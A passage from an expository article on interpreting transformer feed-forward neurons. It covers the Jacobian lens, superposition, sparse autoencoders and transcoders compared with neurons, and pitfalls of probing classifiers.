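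Geva and colleagues had offered another explanation, that the lower layers don't use the same coordinates as the output matrix. Training fits the output matrix to the residual stream after the last layer, so a direction that the matrix decodes as "food" may represent something else in layer 3.

Both explanations depend on the route a contribution takes to the output. A value written in layer 3 stays in the stream, so part of its effect reaches the output matrix directly. It also has indirect effects, because every later layer reads the stream and writes something in response. Vocabulary projection measures only the direct effect. In the last layer, nothing but normalisation is left out, but indirect effects may account for most of the effect of a value written in an early layer.

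The projection can give the wrong answer even when every number in it is correct. Suppose the first slot of the example is in an early layer, and a later layer always adds the first number in the stream to the second, then sets the first to zero. The slot writes (2, 0), so the projection favours A, but the later layer changes this to (0, 2), which favours B.

### The J-lens

Researchers have proposed many corrections, called lenses. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that people can partly interpret. The oldest, the logit lens, applies vocabulary projection to the whole stream in the middle of the model.

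Shone and Dunlap used a newer method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures what later layers do instead of assuming that all layers share coordinates.

The measurement starts with a small nudge to the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. A Jacobian is the matrix that records these shifts. Each of its entries is the rate at which one number in the final stream changes when one number in the earlier stream does. The researchers compute Jacobians for many positions in 1,000 prompts, which resemble the text used in training, and take the average:

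J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at position t′. There is one matrix J_ℓ for each layer. To read a vector h from that layer, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the output matrix, now with one row per token, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The matrix J_ℓ carries the vector forward to the end of the model, and the rest is ordinary vocabulary projection. If J_ℓ changed nothing, the two methods would agree.

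We read a slot by substituting its value for h. In the example, the later layer turns any stream (a, b) into (0, a + b), and J_ℓ is the matrix that does the same. J_ℓ turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), so the lens correctly outputs B.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its use of the concept in that prompt. The researchers wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged across prompts. But the average may not describe any particular text. Suppose the later layer moves the first number in only half of all texts. The slot then pushes towards B in those texts and towards A in the others. The average matrix turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), which makes C the lens's top token, although C isn't the top token in either kind of text. C does score highest on average, since it gets 1.6 every time, while A and B each get 2 in half the texts and 0 in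 the rest. The lens summarises what the slot tends to do, and a researcher who wants to know what it did in a particular sentence needs another method.

Because the J-lens averages over later positions, a token at the top of its list is one that the vector makes the model more likely to say now or later in the text, not just as the next token. The researchers also tried counting only the current position and got qualitatively similar results. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, so it may misjudge a slot that makes a large contribution.

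The researchers found J-lens readings noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Unless extended, the lens can also identify only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, the reviewer expects the lens to be useful but limited in practice, for instance as a source of hypotheses about a model's unusual behaviour.

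Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the noise to averaging, because the J-lens weights all token positions equally and some give very noisy Jacobians. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines these with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious tokens and uses another variant's method, that of the R-lens, for tracing effects backwards through the model. In preliminary tests, it was better than both the J-lens and the R-lens at bringing up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Those tests used activations, however, and a slot's value is a much smaller part of the stream, so a lens that reads the whole stream well may not read every slot well.

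### A nearly fixed basis, and the neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers share the same coordinates by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis, meaning a shared set of directions. If every layer used its own basis, the same value would mean different things in different layers, and slots could not be compared between layers without a translation.

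This partly answers a question that Geva and colleagues left open. They pointed out that a model that only looked up values and added them would have no reason to change coordinates between layers, and they suspected that attention might cause any change. On the new evidence, the coordinates change less than many researchers had assumed.

The J-lens can still be necessary when the basis is fixed. In the example, suppose layer 20 moves the first number into the second. A value of (2, 0) then has the same effect whether a slot writes it in layer 5 or layer 15, so its meaning is fixed across those layers, but vocabulary projection still gets it wrong in both places. Shone and Dunlap found that most layers agree with each other, and they could do so without agreeing with the output matrix. Because the finding covers only most layers, there may also be exceptions.

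The "John" neuron, which is in layer 28 of its model's 32 layers, shows what a reading of the value can add to a list of triggers. Password cracking and the Gospels have no topic in common, so from the trigger side the neuron looks like a mixture. From the output side, it does the same thing in both cases. (They report that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once.)

When the neuron's gate is open, its coefficient is always negative, so the neuron adds the opposite of its stored value. Its coefficient is positive only when the gate is closed. The Swish function then never falls below about −0.28 and is usually much nearer zero, so positive coefficients tend to be small. A researcher who projected the stored value and read the top of the list would therefore see the tokens whose scores the neuron lowers when its gate is open. The stored value lowers the score for "John", so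 a negative coefficient raises it.

The neuron contributes a name that two answers happen to share. Its value doesn't connect the name to hacking or to the Bible, so other parts of the model have to supply that connection. This fits the finding that the neurons involved in a fact are readable even though many of them contribute to it.

### When the layer's choice tops no slot's list

We still can't tell which token the layer as a whole will favour by reading its slots one at a time. In the example, the input (1, 2) gives the slots coefficients of 1, 2 and 0. Their top tokens are A, B and B. The layer's output is (2, 2), which gives A a score of 2, B a score of 2 and C a score of 3.2, so the layer favours C even though C isn't the top token of any slot.

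The scores add up. C gets 1.6 from the first slot and 2 × 0.8 from the second, for a total of 3.2. It was the runner-up on both lists, which the list of top tokens doesn't show. Someone who kept every score and every coefficient could predict the layer's output exactly. In a real layer, hundreds of slots are active at once, and a token far down every list could still have the highest total.

Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 pieces of text it hadn't seen in training and compared each layer's top token with the top tokens of all 4,096 values in that layer. In every layer, the layer's top token matched none of the values' top tokens in at least about 68% of cases.

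A layer's 4,096 values can rank at most 4,096 of the model's 267,744 vocabulary tokens first, or 1.5%. A layer that could only repeat the top token of one of its slots could not predict most words. Combining slots lets a layer rank far more tokens first than it has slots.

In 60% of the cases where the layer did agree with at least one slot, the token to be predicted was a very common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the text was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that a single slot may store a very common pattern whole. That is plausible, but their count included slots that were inactive at the time, so some of the agreement could be coincidence.

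The 2022 study also indicates how much the sum differs from its parts. When students labelled the outputs of whole layers, setting aside function words and punctuation, 19.7% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model fitted a pattern, compared with 55.1% for single values. In GPT-2 the figures were 11.8% and 36.7%. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of values may have meanings that no single value has, and that there are too many combinations to check.

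The same thing happens when the layer's output is added to the stream. One token usually already ranks first in the stream, and in the vast majority of cases it still ranks first afterwards. When the top token does change, the new one is rarely the layer's top token. More often it is a third token that ranked first in neither the stream nor the layer's output. In 100 such cases from the last layer, 34 changes were to a word related in meaning, such as "later" to "earlier", and 66 were to a distant one, such as "people" to "same".

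The 2022 experiments by Geva and colleagues suggest that the stream's top token usually loses its place because other tokens rise past it. In their first study, they had guessed that a layer might work by vetoing the top token. To test this, they looked at the ten largest contributions in each layer and the scores these gave to a token that had just lost first place. The average score was close to zero, at −0.01 in the Wikipedia model and 0.1 in a larger GPT-2. For tokens that had just taken first place for good, the highest score averaged 1.2 in the first model and 8.5 in the second, about twice as high as for the losing tokens. The last few layers are an exception, since some large contributions there strongly lower the top token's score. However, the test covered only ten contributions per layer, so it would miss a veto produced by hundreds of small negative scores adding up.

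## Whether a slot holds one thing or several

Researchers call a slot polysemantic when it seems to deal with several unrelated things. The word covers three different properties, and a slot can have one of them without the others.

A slot may respond to unrelated texts, as the "John" neuron does for password cracking and the Gospels. In a gated layer, it may also contribute unrelated concepts in different texts, even though it has only one value, because its coefficient can change sign. If the value raises the score of "summer" and lowers the score of "invoice", the slot promotes "summer" when its coefficient is positive and "invoice" when it is negative. If the value instead raises the scores of both words, a positive coefficient promotes both at once, even in a text where only one is relevant.

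Which property matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. The "John" neuron would be a poor detector of hacking, but its effect on the output is easy to describe. A slot that always adds "summer" and "invoice" together is harder to explain, because another part of the model has to cancel whichever word doesn't fit.

### Superposition

The neurons that worried researchers were triggered by several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in Korean.

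For example, four slots can represent six features if each feature uses two slots.

| Feature | Slots that respond |
|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 and 2 |
| Citations | 1 and 3 |
| Web requests | 1 and 4 |
| Dialogue | 2 and 3 |
| Recipes | 2 and 4 |
| Chess | 3 and 4 |

The trigger examples of slot 1 mix Korean, citations and web requests, but the layer as a whole still distinguishes the features. A later component can detect Korean by adding the coefficients of slots 1 and 2. If every active slot has a coefficient of 1, the total is 2 for Korean, 0 for chess and 1 for everything else, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out Korean text.

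The scheme fails when features occur together. A Korean text about chess and a recipe with citations both activate all four slots. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for text. Bricken and colleagues cite their group's earlier experiments, in which small networks learned such arrangements when the useful features were rare.

The scheme also affects the values. For slots 1 and 2 to promote Korean words together, both values should favour Korean words. But slot 1 also has to work for citations and web requests, and the simplest solution is a value that favours all three. When slots 1 and 2 respond, both promote Korean words, while the words for each of the other four subjects are promoted by only one slot, so Korean words get the most support. In a layer that used superposition like this, slots would constantly promote unrelated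 concepts at the same time.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three. One is that features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. Two features then share two neurons, and each neuron responds to both, even though there are no more features than neurons.

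Bricken and colleagues give another reason. Suppose a model with a single neuron reads four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token. The neuron can only be on or off. If it responds only to A, the model can always predict A's token correctly, but for the other texts it can do no better than split its probability equally among three tokens. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

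Researchers tried to train models without superposition by letting only a few neurons activate at a time, and in the extreme case only one. Individual neurons could still be polysemantic, and the researchers gave up on the approach.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 slots, but only the eight with the highest coefficients contribute. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of the slots, then used each description to predict which new passages would activate the slot. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for this model, 61% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and 67% for an ordinary model with as many slots. Guessing would give 50%. Sparsity made the slots easier to describe accurately, at least in a small model of simple text.

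In a controlled test of superposition, the researchers trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 slots to imitate one of the same model's sparse layers. For a typical slot in the small layer, about 150 sparse slots made up 80% of the sparse activity that went with it. One slot in the small layer combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The small layer's keys and values also resembled weighted averages of the sparse ones. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was about 0.60, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

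So squeezing a language model's features into fewer slots can produce superposition. It is unclear whether ordinary training does the same, because the small layer was trained to copy a sparse layer rather than to predict text.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are combinations of slots, someone has to find the combinations. The sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to do this. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs to approximate the list of a layer's coefficients, x, as a sum of feature directions:

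x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant vector. The autoencoder computes the strengths as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

where Wₑ is a learned matrix and bₑ another constant vector. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. In the four-slot example, Korean text produces the coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with six features could give that pattern a direction of its own, and one feature would then respond to Korean and nothing else.

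Bricken and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion sets of coefficients. An autoencoder has the same form as a feed-forward layer, since each row of Wₑ acts as a key and each dᵢ as a value. Using one replaces the model's own slots with a larger set of artificial ones, trained to respond rarely.

A transcoder is a similar method that learns to compute a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. It also has only a few features active at a time.

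In 2023, there was a strong case for studying autoencoder features instead of neurons. Individual neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in the one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on the researchers' rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons were mostly poor. Superposition explained why neurons would look mixed, and small networks showed that it could happen. The theory also suggested using autoencoders, which produced features that responded to specific things, had matching effects on the output and corresponded to no single neuron. Similar features also appeared in different models, which would be unlikely if they were artifacts of the autoencoders.

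An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer well without finding the units the layer uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on a sparse model whose slots were known. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder with exactly the right number of features, then looked for the closest match to each true value. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, even though the true values would have been a perfect solution for the autoencoder too.

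### Slots and autoencoders on the same tests

Few researchers had checked whether autoencoder features were better than the slots they replaced. Ye and colleagues did so on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for autoencoders. They tested every feed-forward layer of five models, as well as ready-made autoencoders, ready-made transcoders, and a control with random weights. They also tried keeping only a layer's ten largest coefficients for each token. These are some of the scores for a middle layer in each of two models.

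| Test | All slots | Ten strongest slots | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, Gemma-2-2B | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.817 | – | 0.656 |
| Finding known concepts, Gemma-2-2B | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Splitting simple concepts, Gemma-2-2B (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
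| Separating linked properties, Gemma-2-2B | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

The description score is a judge model's accuracy in a detection test. Ye and colleagues stress how close the methods' scores are, and the differences are usually smaller than the variation between runs and layers. But the random weights score 0.679. In Gemma-2-2B, the slots score 0.031 above the random weights and the autoencoder scores 0.103 above them, a margin over three times as large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the margins are 0.095 and 0.161, respectively.

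Keeping only the ten strongest slots nearly closes the gap in both models, which suggests that weak coefficients made the slots hard to describe. Some of the improvement may come from the selection, since the random score is for all the slots. The ten strongest slots also reproduce only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output.

Slots do better than autoencoders on splitting, which measures whether a simple concept, such as "words starting with S", is scattered over many features. Random weights also do better than autoencoders, so this result is weak evidence in favor of slots. Autoencoders are better at separating linked properties, such as gender and profession, though Ye and colleagues found this score unstable.

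One of the researchers then judged 50 features from each source in Gemma-2-2B, without knowing which source a feature came from, by reading the ten texts that activated it most strongly.

| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slots | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest slots | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Slots and autoencoder features were equally hard to interpret here, and the annotator could make no sense of about 70% of each. Transcoder features were easier to interpret, mostly because they responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark. With one annotator and 50 features per source, only the transcoder's lead is large enough to take seriously.

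Geva and colleagues found a pattern in every slot they examined, but they used a looser standard, which is the main difference from the result of 36 failures out of 50. Their students could name several patterns per slot, each covering as few as three of 25 prefixes. A slot with three or four small patterns would pass that test, but a reader who wants to know what the slot is about would probably call it uninterpretable. The older result is therefore consistent with highly polysemantic slots.

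The models and texts also differ. Geva and colleagues searched their model's training data, while Ye and colleagues searched a sample of web text. Gemma-2-2B also has gated layers, and its texts came only from positions with positive coefficients. For a neuron like the one that adds "John", whose strong coefficients are all negative, the annotator would have seen only texts where the coefficient was weak.

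### Transcoder features that are neurons in disguise

Ye and colleagues tested whether slots and transcoders, which had equal scores, contain the same things. They compared the 9,216 values in the Gemma layer with the directions of 16,384 transcoder features. They counted a pair as aligned if its cosine similarity was above 0.9, and a slot or feature as unaligned if its best match was below 0.3. Only 527 pairs were aligned, which is 5.7% of the slots and 3.2% of the transcoder features, while 41% of the slots and 66% of the features were unaligned.

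The aligned features were easier to interpret. The annotator made sense of 23 out of 50, compared with 9 out of 50 slots that had no counterpart in the transcoder. But many unaligned transcoder features were also interpretable, and 28% of them represented a concept. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split mixed slots into their parts, or that it may have produced features that the layer doesn't have.

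The results in Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggest a much larger overlap. They examined 13 transcoders and called a feature a neuron feature if both its key and its value had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They also treated the positive and negative coefficients of a gated neuron as two separate features. A slot with a negative coefficient adds the exact opposite of its value's direction, and Ye and colleagues' comparison would have missed a transcoder feature that points that way.

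The other difference is that Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how often features were active. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the transcoder's features, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of its activity. A transcoder can therefore have many features that match no neuron and still rely mainly on those that do. This is true only of later layers, since neuron features are rare in the first part of most models.

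The remaining features look less trustworthy. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most features appeared in only one of them. The smallest pair, with about 32,000 features each, shared 9,800, of which 7,600 were neuron features. The largest pair, with a million each, shared 22,000, of which just under half were neuron features. In one of the two training set-ups, the features that matched no neuron had also stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

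The exceptions look a lot like superposition. Transcoders had features for many specific two-word phrases, while almost no neuron in the ordinary models responded most strongly to the phrase it was supposed to detect. A mixture-of-experts model, which has far more neurons, had a matching neuron for 20% of the phrases. Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each also responded to other things. A transcoder combined two to four neurons into a feature that was only about red, much like the pair of slots for Korean text. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features.

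### The case for neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped introduce the idea of superposition, rejected it in an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

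Where neurons do seem mixed, Cammarata thinks the usual cause is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step followed from the last, but someone who saw only the examples that trigger the finished neuron might think training had combined two unrelated things.

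Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the network had mixed concepts because it was short of neurons, these changes shouldn't have helped. Smaller versions of the improved model had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

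This is the opposite of what Korznikov and colleagues saw when they compressed a sparse layer into fewer slots. But the two experiments differ in nearly every respect. Cammarata trained image models from scratch, while Korznikov's smaller layer had to reproduce a fixed set of story features and could not learn coarser ones instead. Cammarata's experiment is closer to how language models are trained, but it used image models.

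Tigges and colleagues provide the companion study on language. They point out that calling a neuron polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept, so they sort its responses by their function in the model. For each response, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. They then group similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. (Their analysis includes random directions as baselines, a control that the results for BERT made essential.)

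Modes can explain how a model handles a mixed neuron. If different earlier neurons activate it for each meaning, and different later neurons use its output, the rest of the model can distinguish the meanings.

In the finding most directly relevant to superposition, Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the four-slot example, every slot does this whenever it responds. Taken at face value, the result means that most mixing is on the trigger side, as in the "John" neuron, and that few neurons are in superposition on the output side.

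A value that blended 150 features, like the ones in the compressed story model, would look like noise rather than two clear concepts. A low rate of double meanings is strong evidence that a slot holds one thing only if most of the values are readable. Shone and Dunlap read them with the J-lens, which is noisy in early layers.

Neurons also work well as units for studying larger mechanisms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

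### What the weak responses do

Much of the disagreement is about weak responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a judge could tell the texts for one neuron from those for another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on texts that drew the strongest responses, but noticeably worse on texts from the neuron's whole range. Cammarata agrees that the number of things a neuron responds to depends on how weak a response one counts, but says that the weak responses are mostly to related things. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

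Goodfire's defence is that weak responses hardly matter, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts of its test model raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, counting the neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's test model also has a shared expert, which runs for every token and which Goodfire had left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model needed 12% of its active neurons.

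This corrects the headline figure but does not overturn it. Twelve per cent is still a small share, and each neuron could still have a single function even if each token requires many of them. The model is harder to understand as a whole, though, because explaining one token means accounting for 286,000 neurons, even if each is clear on its own.

A rise of 2.9% is not obviously negligible either. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 small models in which the loss is proportional to the number of slots per layer raised to the power −0.038. By this formula, halving the number of slots raises the loss by about 2.7%. Their models are very simple, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a layer's weak responses could matter about as much as half of its slots.

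inneratom-ai found another possible source of cleanness in mixture-of-experts models. The router, which sends each token to a few experts, has already sorted the tokens before any neuron in an expert responds. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the tokens instead. Some of what looks like a neuron's own selectivity may therefore come from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

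### How easily a neuron can pass

Whether a neuron appears to have one job also depends on which texts researchers examine. testingthewaters asks for tests on material unlike ordinary documents: made-up patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A neuron with one job in web text could have a different one in any of these.

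The standard may be generous. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" leaves the judge to decide what is main, what is small and what is related. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on these choices and shouldn't be relied on heavily. Anyone who knows how the neuron developed can see why "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together, but people are good at finding connections, and a determined reader could probably also link two things that share a neuron by accident.

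Watching neurons develop during training is a good safeguard, since an offshoot should appear next to something the neuron already detects. But estimating the percentage of neurons with one main job requires a control. Researchers could make fake neurons by combining the examples that trigger two unrelated neurons, mix these with real neurons and random directions, and ask judges who don't know which is which how many have one main job. The researchers would have to set the standard in advance and choose texts from the whole range of coefficients, with more from the parts that affect the output most. Cammarata's estimate would be convincing if the judges passed 90% of the real neurons and few of the fakes, but it would mean very little if they passed most of the fakes. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

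Even a high pass rate would not rule out superposition among the remaining neurons or in the weak responses. A later component that uses a combination of mixed neurons as a unit would be more direct evidence of superposition. In the four-slot example, the Korean detector stays off when slot 1 or slot 2 responds alone and switches on when both do. To look for the same behaviour in a real model, researchers could switch off the three neurons for "red" one at a time and then together, and check which later neurons depend on the combination. The best-known supposed example of such a circuit was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found it with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published example.

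## What a trained probe can recover from slots

To find where a model represents a property, such as whether a text is in French, researchers can search for slots that carry it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the model's internal numbers, which for feed-forward slots are the coefficients. A linear probe multiplies each coefficient by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts that the property is present if the total exceeds a threshold.

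People draw three different conclusions when a probe succeeds. The first is that the information is present, which means only that some function of the coefficients, however complicated, gives the right answer. The second is that the information is easy to read out, so that a weighted sum of the coefficients is enough to recover it. The third is that the model uses the information when it predicts text.

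Showing that a slot contains some information means little by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a model's representations preserve the input without loss, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Such a probe could also learn the task from the text itself.

### Choosing a few slots

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted probes to a few slots at a time, a method known as sparse probing. They looked for more than 100 properties in seven models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The procedure for one property and one layer is:

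1. Record every slot's coefficient on texts with and without the property. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average each coefficient over the passage.
2. Choose k slots. A layer with 4,096 slots has over 11 billion sets of three, so the researchers first kept only the slots whose average coefficient differed most between the two groups of texts. For small k, an algorithm then finds the best remaining set. For larger k, they trained a probe on many slots and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.
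3. Train a linear probe on those k coefficients alone.
4. Test it on new texts. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's yes answers that are right and R is the share of texts with the property that it finds.
5. Repeat with other values of k, from 256 down to 1.

In the earlier example of four slots that represent six features, slot 1 responds to Korean, citations and web requests. If all six features are equally common, a probe that reads only slot 1 finds all the Korean texts, but only a third of the texts it flags are Korean, so its F1 score is 0.5. A probe that reads slots 1 and 2 has an F1 score of 1.

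Gurnee and colleagues found both situations in real models. Some neurons were active almost only in French text, and another responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Detecting the phrase "social security", by contrast, required three neurons. Each responded to the phrase and mostly did not respond to either word alone, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three coefficients separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

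A probe may need several slots to detect a feature even when the model isn't using superposition. For example, a model could represent living female soccer players with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe for the combination would do badly with one slot and well with three, even though each neuron has a single clear meaning.

The score also depends on the choice of texts without the property. When the researchers compared phrases like "prime factors" only with other phrases containing one of the two words, many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors. A wider search showed that these neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which were too rare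 in the random comparison texts to affect the score.

### Did the slots supply the answer, or did the probe?

A probe's success at predicting a property from certain slots shows that those slots represent the property only if the probe found it in the coefficients, rather than learning the task from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang tested this assumption with control tasks. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict random tags, one for each word in the vocabulary. Because each word kept its tag wherever it appeared, a probe could succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

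| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes perform equally well. But the large one can memorise almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first.

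A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. The control task itself has also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation, unlike in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe still reached 74% on a control task, although other tests had shown it to be selective, and questions whether such a score is due to the probe alone. That doubt seems right, since a probe can memorise a word's tag only if the vector identifies the word.

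A control also rules out only the shortcut it is designed to test. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the second control's by an average of about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random state that recovers the answer above a random state that doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

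Sparse probes have little room to memorise, since a probe with one slot learns only a weight and a threshold. But the slot is chosen from thousands, and the best one may match the labels by chance or because of a quirk in how the dataset was built. A test on new texts can reveal a chance match, but it won't reveal the quirk, because the test texts will have it too.

### Did the probe pick the right neurons?

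A successful probe might not identify the neurons that matter most. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of BERT. Their neurons, like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues, are coordinates of BERT's vectors rather than slots, but a probe used to rank slots could also miss the ones that matter most.

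Researchers had been using a probe to rank neurons, then judging the ranking by how well the same probe did with the top few. Antverg and Belinkov separated the ranking's effect from the probe's by giving each probe the other's ranking, a random ranking and a reversed one. In some cases, a probe that assumes normally distributed activations did better with the neurons it ranked last than a linear probe did with the neurons it ranked first. The accuracy came from the probe memorising words, so it was weak evidence about the ranking's quality. Gurnee and colleagues designed their search to address this problem. When choosing only a few slots, it finds the best set among those it considers, so a bad ranking can't distort the result.

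Antverg and Belinkov then moved each top-ranked neuron towards its average for the opposite property and checked whether the model produced the same word in a different form. For Spanish gender in layer 2, this worked for 25% of words with 80 neurons from the bell-curve ranking, 29% with 50 from the linear ranking, and 37% with 50 from a ranking that compared averages without a probe. The last ranking had an advantage because it selects the neurons with the largest difference in averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The two probe rankings don't share this advantage, and in most cases the one from the usually more accurate probe was less effective.

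### Random networks pass some of the same tests

Even a selective probe may recover something that the model never learned to represent. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random invertible matrix R, so that its output is y = xR. For any linear probe with weights w,

x·w = y·(R⁻¹w)

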